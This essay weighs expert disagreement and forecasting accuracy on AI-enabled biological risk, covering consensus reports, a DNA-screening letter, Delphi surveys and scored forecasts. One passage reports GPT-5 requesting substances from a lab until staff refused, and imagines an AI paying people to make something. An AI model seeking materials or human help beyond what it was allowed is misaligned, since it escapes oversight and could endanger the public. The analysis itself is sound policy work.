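Some assessments seem to contradict each other only because they were made at different times. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the reassuring review of December 2024 with OpenAI's warning in April 2025 that its models were approaching its "high" risk level. The post describes this as OpenAI reversing its own assessment, but both judgements may have been right, because OpenAI had newer models by April and a model can approach a risk level without having reached it.

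### What will future models do?

Endy, Esvelt and Guerra all expect AI to matter more in future. Endy is thinking mainly of models trained on biological data. Esvelt also expects general LLMs to find more dangerous combinations of existing knowledge.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist, doubts that biological models will progress so easily. His *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* responds to a July 2026 discussion between Relman, Allison Berke of RAND and Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Berke said "sure" when asked whether AI could start a pandemic, and Wain-Hobson asks how she could know. The researchers who used AI to design bacteriophages trained it on 14,266 genomes from one group of these viruses. Far less data exists on the traits that would matter in a human pandemic.

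He also points out that the researchers built 285 of the designs and only 16 worked, about 5.6%, and asks whether that is a success or a failure. The answer depends on how many designs someone can test. A person with one attempt would fail about 94% of the time, but a team that can test hundreds should expect several to work. Esvelt makes this argument when he writes that most biological projects fail but enough "shots on goal" would still be a serious problem. Results from bacteriophages can't settle the matter for either of them.

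Wain-Hobson and Esvelt disagree about how far AI could get with the available data. Smith sides with Esvelt, arguing that existing data may contain much more information than people have extracted, and that AI companies are buying more data and robotic laboratories to produce it. Researchers could safely investigate this disagreement by checking whether models improve on harmless design tasks when they have little data.

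But Wain-Hobson takes biological risk seriously. He has written weekly essays against dangerous virology since January 2024, and he complains that scientists have been making risky changes to viruses for 20 years without AI. Someone can think a man-made pandemic is a serious danger and also think AI adds little to it.

### Who would be using AI?

Belloux says that biological weapons are hard to direct and logistically complicated, so someone who wants to kill has better options. This claim about what attackers would choose does not contradict Esvelt, who is writing about what they could do. Belloux's argument is strongest for people with a particular enemy in mind and weaker for the rare person who would not care who died.

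In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries instead about people who already want to do harm and could get the ability from AI.

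The rarity of attacks by biologists is compatible with Amodei's fear that AI will make many more people capable of one. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt an attack if they could. Among 100,000 capable people, there would probably be no attackers. If AI made 20 million people capable, there would be about 20. The rarity of past attacks is therefore less reassuring about everyone else than about biologists. Amodei's fear also depends on AI making so many people capable, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts.

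However, her expectations depend on the user's experience. She expects a group with no background in biology to have so much to learn that it might never succeed. Civilian biologists would start much further ahead but might still need years, and former weapons scientists would have the least to relearn. A specialist could accept all of this and still be very worried about AI in a state laboratory.

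Kelly and Scharfman consider another possibility, an AI that itself tries to get something made, and disagree about how much of an obstacle its need for human cooperation would be. Kelly says that people stopped GPT-5 by refusing to hand over the substances it asked for. Scharfman thinks an AI could find someone willing to do the work for money, and that this is a more immediate threat than a machine acting alone. In Kelly's example, the staff of one legitimate laboratory refused, but an AI looking for help might need only one person to agree.

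We can also learn little from his example about people who choose to work with AI. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The scientist Stephen Turner concluded that AI was making biological engineering more accessible. Kelly and Turner could both be right, since staff might refuse a suspicious request and AI might still be very useful to staff who want its help.

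### How much should a small chance count?

Two experts can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about what to do. Esvelt's concern has always been partly about the scale of a possible catastrophe. In 2023, Axios' *Another AI threat* quoted him as writing that even a relatively mild pandemic virus could kill more people than any nuclear device. In his 2026 post, he asks colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. A biologist could think such a disaster very unlikely and still agree to that request.

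People usually compare rare disasters with common ones by multiplying each one's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. The result depends heavily on the probability. Smith imagines AI raising the chance that a doomsday weapon works at the first attempt from 0.000001% to 0.1%. If success killed all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths per attempt would rise from 80 to 8 million. Smith offers these probabilities only as an illustration, and both are far too small to check against experience. Someone who uses this method to justify a very expensive policy needs a good reason for choosing one probability over the other.

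Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to starting from the worst case. She thinks that natural outbreaks are much more likely than bioterrorism, and that exaggerated fears after the September 2001 attacks led the United States to spend money on ineffective programmes. She wants governments to study how scientists really use AI before regulating it, and in the meantime to strengthen export controls and introduce inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

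Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Guerra disagree about when to act. Guerra would build new defences before the evidence is conclusive, because proof might not come until there is an attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley fears that policies based on speculation will hold back useful research and miss the real obstacles to making a weapon. Guerra's approach is easier to defend for disease surveillance, which also helps with natural outbreaks, than for restrictions that would be useful only if AI turned out to be dangerous.

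People sometimes agree on defensive measures while still disagreeing about the risk. Smith debated the technologist Ramez Naam, who thinks that a doomsday virus is out of reach even for AI. Smith's arguments about the danger hardly changed his mind. The two agreed much more once Smith turned to possible defences, such as monitoring DNA synthesis, detecting new pathogens early and developing vaccines faster.

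## How does the field reach and announce agreement?

Smith and Naam agreed on defences but not on the danger. Larger groups of specialists have done much the same, and people often cite the result as an expert consensus. How much such a consensus means depends on who picked the experts, what happened when they disagreed and what they endorsed.

Four documents from 2025 and 2026 are the usual candidates for statements of agreement in the field. They are the US National Academies' report on AI in the life sciences, the International AI Safety Report 2026, FAI's open letter on DNA screening (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026), and a survey of 272 AI experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by 80,000 Hours from 2024, is a useful comparison because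 the interviewees did not have to agree with one another.

| Document | Who chose the participants | What happens to disagreement | What readers cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies report | The Academies | The committee settles on one text | Drafts and reviewers' comments |
| International AI Safety Report | Its organisers, with governments nominating advisers | The text can describe it | Which contributor held which view |
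| DNA screening letter | Two think tanks | People who disagree do not sign | Who declined |
| Survey of 272 experts | The researchers, who also accepted volunteers | It disappears into an average | Who gave which answer |
| Anonymous interviews | 80,000 Hours | Each answer stands alone | Who the experts are |

### A committee with a fixed task

The National Academies are private institutions that advise the American government. A 2023 presidential order required the Department of Defense to commission the Academies to study AI and biosecurity. The department helped pay for the study and define its scope, and the Academies chose the study committee's 12 members.

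Their task was to consider AI-enabled biological design tools and the data that train them, with a focus on diseases that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. The report's conclusions are therefore mainly about biological AI models, not chatbots.

Committee members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, but they may already have ties to the National Academies. Patrick Boyle of Ginkgo Bioworks had already worked on two National Academies studies. One of them, in 2018, produced the framework for judging risk that the new committee recommended using alongside its own findings. He also sits on one of the boards that oversaw the new report. That experience is useful, but it makes the 2025 report less independent of the Academies' earlier work than it may seem.

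Nine outside reviewers read a draft. They included McKelvey, who argues jointly with Brent that existing LLMs raise the risk of biological weapons, and Filippa Lentzos, who thinks AI mainly amplifies expertise that people already have. So the Academies sought criticism from more than one side. But they did not show the reviewers the final draft or ask them to endorse the conclusions, and they keep the reviewers' comments confidential. Readers cannot tell whether McKelvey or Lentzos objected to anything, so neither can be counted as a supporter.

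The committee concluded that existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably be local. The tools could model only some of the features that make a pathogen more dangerous. None could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train a tool to do so. One member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed.

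Later in 2025, a team led by Brian Hie announced the AI-designed bacteriophages. Hie had written the committee's background paper on AI models. Whether the bacteriophages proved the committee wrong depends on what "from scratch" means, since the model had learned from thousands of related viruses.

The committee had expected its findings to go out of date. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which developments to watch for and reassess the risk when one occurs. One of its examples is a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. Specialists who agree on that trigger could still argue about whether 16 successes in 285 attempts meets it.

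### About 100 contributors

The International AI Safety Report covers the main risks of general-purpose AI, including biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts, including Moulange, contributed to the 2026 edition. More than 30 governments and international bodies nominated people to an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text.

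The report summarises research and does not recommend particular policies, so its contributors have not endorsed any. It can also say that the evidence is unclear or that experts disagree, which makes it easier for 100 people to put their names to it. For example, a worried specialist and a sceptical one could both accept its finding that companies "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices, but draw opposite conclusions from it.

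Most of the contributors specialise in AI or its governance. Someone who wrote about labour markets or reviewed a chapter on cyberattacks added nothing to the evidence on viruses, so "a hundred experts agree" would be a poor description of the biological part.

### A letter with 127 names

Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the June 2026 letter, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The letter had 69 signatories at publication, and FAI's list has since grown by 58.

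The signatories want American law to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, and makers of the machines that produce it, to check orders for dangerous sequences and confirm that customers are legitimate. Sellers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. The signatories ask Congress to act in its current session.

The letter is cautious about AI itself. It notes that AI systems outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and says there is "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers will erode. It also states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

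Other people's summaries of the letter were less careful. Ben Brooks, who signed it, described it as about "biorisk in AI" in a comment in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). A newsletter from a US commission on biotechnology, NSCEB (2026), called the 69 signatories "AI and national security leaders", although they also included biologists and the heads of DNA companies. A reader who saw only these summaries might think the letter was a warning about AI.

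Brooks also mentioned the letter's "unusual bedfellows". Their variety is the letter's main strength, because people with such different interests are unlikely to have made the same mistake for the same reason. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a group that releases open models.

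Some of them, however, gave up little by signing. Mandatory screening would require work from DNA companies but not restrict what AI companies release. The DNA companies that signed may already screen their orders, in which case a law would mainly impose the same costs on their competitors. These signatures are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the signatories think AI is, though none of this is a reason to oppose screening.

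There are also fewer separate opinions than names, because some signatories work for the same or related organisations. Of the first 69 signatories, five work for OpenAI or its foundation, four for the DNA company Twist Bioscience and three for its competitor Ansa Biotechnologies. Another five work for the two organising think tanks or FAI's sister organisation. These 17 people make up about a quarter of the original list.

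A letter also doesn't list the people who declined to sign it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Nobel prize-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna said the same month that she was "not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea". Her name is not on FAI's list. She may have declined, or nobody may have asked her. She could have signed without contradicting her remark about chatbots.

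### 272 experts in three rounds

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in several rounds and shows them the group's answers in between, so that they can change their minds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds from September to November 2025.

To qualify, a participant needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Neither route required any background in biology. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations it could track, 163 completed the survey. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

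The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and participants estimated the severity only of those they claimed to know about. Of the participants, 84 claimed expertise in a category that combined cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. On average, they gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 12% chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

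The 21% estimate covers malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons as well as biological risk. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. One participant wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage each year than the catastrophic level requires. That person's answer may have had nothing to do with disease, and nobody can separate out the biological part of the average.

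It is not a consensus either, because the team did not test the probabilities of harm for consensus. It reported averages and added that the experts "diverge sharply" over catastrophic outcomes. The study did apply a strict consensus test to ratings of who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of the ratings had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a majority had to match the median exactly. (The paper gives the required majority as 60% in its main text and 50% in an appendix.)

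A group can have the same average answer whether its members agree or disagree. The average would be 21% if all 84 people had answered 21%, but also if a fifth of them had answered 85% and the rest 5%. In the second case, nobody would hold the view that a headline attributed to them all.

The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%, which indicates roughly how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. The interval does not account for mistakes that all such experts make, and asking more of them would not correct those mistakes.

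When the team asked all 272 participants to choose the three risks that worried them most, the category that includes weapons came first, but only 26.8% chose it.

### What anonymity changes

Anemone Franz and Tessa Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours. They promised anonymity to encourage candid answers because, they wrote, disagreements in the field "can get contentious". The experts included government policymakers, grant-makers and researchers, all at least mid-career. 80,000 Hours published their answers about AI in 2024, roughly a year after the interviews.

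Expert 4 thought that AI would lower knowledge barriers sooner than expected, including not knowing what to ask. Expert 10 said that designing new pathogens might be feasible in months or years, rather than the decades people had expected. But Expert 3 doubted that language models could give anyone information they could not find with Google. Expert 9 had heard for 20 years that each new technology would let anyone become a bioterrorist, and found the discussion "a little too alarmist". Expert 5 called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat.

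80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* summarizes its interviews by saying that the experts generally agreed that AI posed new risks but not on how large or immediate they were. A consensus statement that reported only the agreement would be accurate, but it would leave out nearly everything interesting in the interviews.

Anonymity probably made it easier for Expert 5 to dismiss some researchers' warnings as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". People in a small field have good reasons not to say that under their own names when they review one another's work and many depend on the same funder. Anonymity also meant that grant-makers could speak without applicants treating their opinions as hints about what to propose.

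In return, readers lose most ways to check what they are told. Expert 5 refers to "the homology-based screening that we do" and wants the federal government to pay for better screening tools. The advice may be excellent, but readers cannot tell whether the speaker would receive any of the money. They also cannot follow one expert's views through the series, because the numbering changes from one part to the next. If Expert 10's prediction fails, outsiders will not know whose track record it should count against.

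Anonymity doesn't explain all the disagreement. The interviewers asked open questions and printed the answers separately, whereas a committee has to produce a text that all its members can accept. The Delphi study also kept its answers anonymous, yet most people will know it only for its averages. Specialists also disagree under their own names, as Endy, Esvelt and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley show. Nobody appears to have asked the same specialists the same questions with and without their names, which would show how much anonymity matters.

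### What they agree on in 2026

No survey covers the whole field, but the public documents and statements suggest where agreement stops.

| Subject | Widely agreed | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Leading LLMs beat virologists on written laboratory questions | How much this helps a person at the bench |
| Biological AI models | Someone still has to make and test a design | How soon a model could design a dangerous human virus |
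| Users | AI can be useful to people with scientific training | Whether amateurs, trained people or states gain the most that matters |
| Policy | DNA companies should screen their orders | Whether to restrict open models or biological data |
| Overall risk | It could grow as AI improves | How large it is now |

The dispute about users is partly about where to put safeguards. The 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Moulange gives his view that "mid-tier actors (not amateurs)" are getting the most dangerous help from AI tools for biology. If he is right, tests on complete beginners will miss much of the problem.

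DNA screening is the clearest case of experts agreeing on a measure while disagreeing about the risk. Among the anonymous experts, Expert 1 thought AI created an urgent danger and strong screening might be the most effective response. Expert 5 thought chatbots posed no threat but also wanted better screening, because of biological AI models. Endy, Esvelt and Relman, who hold different views of the danger, all signed the 2026 letter. So did Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels of Biosafety Now, a group mainly concerned with risky research on pathogens, with or without AI.

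A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that screening cost $50 million a year and would prevent one attack in ten, and that an attack would cost $1 trillion. Screening would pay for itself if the yearly chance of an attack was above

$50 million ÷ (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 0.05%

Any cheap and useful measure will attract people with very different estimates. To use invented figures, someone who puts the chance of an attack at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 2% should both sign the letter, although the second thinks an attack is 20 times as likely.

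The two would disagree about a more expensive measure. An equally effective restriction on AI that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself only if the yearly chance were above 1%. This may be why the widest coalition in the field formed around screening rather than limits on open models. But specialists differ over which measures are easy to support. In the interviews, Expert 8 counted both universal DNA screening and controlled access to highly capable AI models among the "no-brainer" steps, but called controls on the data that train AI a "really tough question".

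Even on screening, experts agree less than the letter suggests. The letter calls screening one of the best understood and least disruptive measures available. A year earlier, the National Academies committee had said that screening needed more research to become an efficient control point, and that biologists should help assess its effects on preparedness for outbreaks. Someone could consistently support a law now and better methods later, but a signature on the letter does not show that existing methods are good enough.

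Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative and signed the letter, wants screening to be one of several safeguards, including controls on who can use the most capable tools. Other signatories may well have signed because they hoped screening would make such controls unnecessary.

### How many opinions are 46 experts worth?

Similar answers from 46 experts amount to 46 separate pieces of evidence only if each expert reached an answer independently. In this field, specialists read the same few trials, attend the same workshops and often share a funder, so a mistake in one influential study can mislead many of them at once.

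The same people also contributed to documents that look separate. Endy reviewed the National Academies report, Nancy Connell worked on it as a staff member, and David Baker and Eric Horvitz spoke at the committee's first meeting. All four later signed the DNA screening letter, so the report and the letter are not fully independent evidence of agreement.

Statisticians have a standard way to adjust for this. If n experts are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of this many independent experts:

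effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation is 0 if one expert's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they all make exactly the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey had 46 experts. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, the formula gives

46 / (1 + 45 × 0.3) = 46 / 14.5 ≈ 3.2

So the 46 would count as about three independent experts. Inviting more people of the same kind would barely help, because at that correlation 272 experts would count as 3.3, and no number could count as more than 3.34. A few people who work from different evidence would add more than another 200 from the same workshops.

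Nobody knows the true correlation between experts' errors in this field, because measuring it would take many questions with known answers, and there are few. If the correlation were 0.1, the 46 experts would provide as much information as about eight independent ones. At 0.05, they would provide as much as about 14. A Delphi study may raise the correlation, because participants see one another's answers before revising their own. It may also improve each answer, because participants who misunderstood the question or missed an important study can correct their mistake.

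However, the data that experts share may be good. Doctors who say that smoking causes lung cancer have mostly read the same studies, and nobody trusts their advice less for it. The formula measures only how much is gained by asking 46 experts instead of one, not how good that one expert's information is.

Suppose 46 specialists are estimating a percentage. If each is typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by about 1.5 points. If they instead all use the same excellent data, so that each is typically wrong by only 2 points but their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average will typically be wrong by about 1.1 points. The average is slightly more accurate in the second case, even though the group has far fewer independent opinions.

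The weight that agreement among specialists deserves therefore depends on the quality of the evidence they share, which varies from claim to claim. Their agreement on how LLMs score on written tests deserves a good deal of weight, because other teams can check the data by running the tests again. Their estimates of the chance of an AI-enabled epidemic rest on a handful of historical attacks, a few trials and one another's estimates, and agreeing on a figure would not improve that evidence.

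## How accurate have expert forecasts been?

A group that agrees on a figure can still be wrong, and the best check is to compare its forecasts with what happened. Experts on biological weapons published forecasts with specific dates long before chatbots existed, and several of those dates have passed.

### Forecasts that have come due

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports their estimates of how likely "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" was. The median estimate was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The averages were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because some people gave very large figures. For the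 ten-year period, three people put the risk below 4% and four put it at 97% or more.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras revisited the survey nearly 20 years later in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). No such attack had happened, and they judged the experts to be poor predictors. That judgment is fair for the experts who answered 97% but harsh for the median forecast. An event with a 20% chance of happening within ten years fails to happen four times out of five, so ten years without an attack do not show that 20% was wrong. The blog Arms Control Wonk made a similar mistake in 2009, when the five-year forecasts had nearly expired, by suggesting that 2010 would have to be gruesome for them to be valid.

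The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The event did not happen here, so an answer of 20% scores 0.04, 50% scores 0.25 and 97% scores 0.94. The three people who answered below 4% did best, but an optimist who knew nothing about biology would have done just as well, so it takes many forecasts to tell skill from temperament.

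Lugar also asked about nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks, which helps a little. The ten-year medians were 20% for nuclear, 20% for biological, 15% for chemical and 40% for radiological. If the four risks were independent, the chance of getting through the decade without any of these attacks would be

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 0.33

Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, but he still thought the experts' answers implied a combined risk of up to 70%. A decade with no attack of any kind was therefore mildly surprising, and is weak evidence that the experts' figures were too high.

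The way Lugar chose the experts is a better reason to doubt the figures. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons, and he asked people whose opinions he valued. The 85 included fellow senator Sam Nunn, who had co-written the American programme to secure former Soviet weapons with him. Nobody in the group thought their own country was spending too much on the problem.

Some experts may have answered 50% to mean that they had no idea, as people often do. Across all the questions about attacks, Booker and colleagues found that about 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges. The type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only about 8% of the variation in the answers, so most of it presumably came from differences between the experts.

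Lugar said clearly that he had not run a scientific poll, but few of the people who quoted him mentioned this. Of the 119 documents that Booker and colleagues found citing the survey up to mid-2023, only 14 criticised its methods or results outright. Another 15 raised concerns but still used the figures. For example, John Halstead warned in a report on biological and other catastrophes that such surveys were probably biased, but thought they "at least suggest that the risk is non-negligible".

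The best-known forecast of the period came from a commission on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) that the US Congress had set up. In *World at Risk*, published in December 2008, the WMD Commission wrote that it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

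No attack of the kind most readers would have imagined had happened by the end of 2013, but it is still hard to mark the forecast wrong. The commissioners had made it conditional, with the words "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", so they could say afterwards that the world had listened. They had also left room for a very small attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, one of the nine commissioners, Henry Sokolski, said the forecast depended on a government estimate under which an attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama and others. Nobody died, but the letters would make the forecast correct under a loose enough definition of an attack.

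The commissioners did not explain where "more likely than not" came from. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that their only justification in over 100 pages was that they had talked to lots of experts. In January 2010 the WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast and called it unanimous, although Sokolski had publicly criticised it a year earlier.

The last of these older forecasts expired in 2025. For *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, a Delphi study published in *Science*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked 59 experts in biology and security how likely a large-scale attack with biological weapons was within ten years. No such attack is publicly known. However, in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a talk to diplomats in Geneva, Boddie (2015) described "large disagreement" among the 59, even though they had answered in two rounds with feedback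 in between. Their opinions were so far apart that some of the experts would have looked right whether or not an attack happened.

The experts did agree that a state was less likely to carry out an attack than terrorists or other groups. That view cannot be confirmed either, because there was no known attack by anyone in the ten years.

### The 2022 tournament

Later surveys define the event more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. Participants estimated the chance that disease would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that the specialists' median estimate was 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' median of 0.012%.

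Only seven of the specialists answered that question in the final survey. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly through existential-risk organisations, so the 1.01% is weak evidence of what biosecurity specialists generally believe. Every group in the tournament thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe.

The two groups' estimates were much closer for individual routes to a catastrophe, such as a laboratory leak or a state using weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates for these routes. Or the specialists may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Participants could not settle this by discussion because the organisers kept the extinction questions out of the main tournament. The organisers feared that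 written reasons would create information hazards (true information that could help someone do harm).

### The fivefold figure

The most quoted estimate of how much AI adds to biological risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

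The Forecasting Research Institute then asked how that figure would change in 13 scenarios in which AI reached certain milestones by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high, if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other scenarios produced rises of a similar size, and the superforecasters' answers resembled the experts', according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

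Most participants expected that AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio measured this and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than those participants expected. AI had probably also reached another of the milestones, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

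SecureBio scientists helped write both the study and the test. This conflict of interest is unlikely to have affected the error in timing, because participants made their forecasts before anyone had the result, and other groups can check o3's score. It matters more for the choice of milestone, because SecureBio has an interest in people seeing a high score on its test as a warning of catastrophe, and the survey encouraged that view.

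Experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test. AI has now passed it, but that does not establish that the risk is 1.5%, because a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of its condition. An expert who expected AI to match the virologists in 2035, but has to imagine it happening in early 2026, will infer that AI in general is moving much faster than expected. The 1.5% figure may therefore include the risk from everything else that such an AI could do.

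Some arithmetic shows how surprised these experts would have been. Suppose an expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026 and at 0.2% if it did not. The overall forecast has to be an average of the two, weighted by q, the expert's probability that AI would pass:

1.5q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.3

This gives q ≈ 0.08, so the expert thought there was only about an 8% chance of AI passing in time. Even if the risk without that milestone were zero, q could be at most 20%. The published figures are medians, which need not fit the equation exactly, but one person's consistent forecasts would. Someone who held these views in early 2025 should have changed them substantially after the news about o3, either by raising their risk estimate or by deciding that the test mattered less.

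A later survey suggests that people did not raise their estimates of the risk. After o3's result, the institute asked 77 other forecasters and specialists about 2028, and their median was again 0.3%, even though the definition was broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is rough, because the groups may have differed and some people may not have heard about o3. They may also have expected companies' safeguards to work. Still, if passing the test had convinced specialists that the risk was five times higher, this median should have been higher. The fivefold figure is better read as the experts' guess about how they would react than as a measurement of what AI has done.

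It is also small compared with the disagreement between individuals. In the later survey, a quarter of the people put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times higher.

The experts in the 2025 study were fairly optimistic about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the lower figure as close to the baseline. But these are also forecasts, and nobody has been able to compare them with results.

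In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute finished another survey that produced a fivefold figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. The question defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, whether or not biology was involved.

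### Forecasting the laboratory trial

Forecasts about the Active Site trial could be scored within months. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many of the novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet alone | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
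| Biosecurity experts | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

All three groups expected too much of the novices, and the virologists were furthest off. They forecast that 40% of people with LLMs would finish the tasks, nearly eight times the actual rate of 4 in 77. The small number of successes doesn't explain an error that large, because the result is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 13%. The superforecasters' 16% is just outside that range, and their forecast for the internet group was very accurate.

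The evidence that generalists beat virologists is thin, as the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The closest to significance was the gap between the virologists' 40% and the 20% for everyone else in the LLM group (P = 0.065). When the institute drew repeated random samples from its forecasters, the ranking held in more than three-quarters of them. The institute considers this robust, but a ranking that may fail in up to a quarter of samples is not very secure.

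The two forecasts also concern a single trial. As with the Lugar survey, people who tend to give low numbers will look skilful when the result is low. If half the novices had succeeded, the virologists would have looked skilful instead.

The virologists predicted the relative effect of LLMs more accurately than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that LLMs would make a novice 1.3 times as likely to finish, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2 times. The trial's raw ratio was 0.8, and its researchers' best estimate from all five tasks was 1.4. So the virologists' main mistake was to think the work was easy for beginners, with or without AI. Perhaps they were picturing their own students, who have a supervisor to ask. The forecasters with the most laboratory experience underestimated the difficulty most, although sceptics often attribute this mistake to people without such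 experience.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's own count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although its summary says that most revised theirs down slightly.

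That is a modest reaction to a result that surprised most of them. It may be reasonable, since the trial covered only part of the risk chain and few people in either group finished. The 15 people who had forecast the trial best, ten of them superforecasters and none of them virologists, also lowered their estimate only a little, from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their lower starting figure does not prove that the risk is lower, because someone can correctly predict how undergraduates will do in a laboratory without knowing how many people want to cause an epidemic.

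The institute also asked about a more alarming hypothetical trial, in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and only 5% without. The median risk estimate slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%. This seems inconsistent with the 2025 study, in which a high score on a written test multiplied the estimated risk by five. Success in the lab is much closer to what an attacker would need, so it should raise the estimate more. The surveys used different people and wording, but the mismatch is another reason not to rely on either multiplier.

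Some of the new forecasts will be easy to check. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with LLMs to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their first guess for the 2025 models had been 27%. They may have lowered their forecasts too much, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer give some of the bad advice that held the novices back.

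### Too slow on tests, too high in the laboratory

Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on written questions, but they then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Neither a general tendency to exaggerate the danger nor a general tendency to underrate AI would explain both errors.

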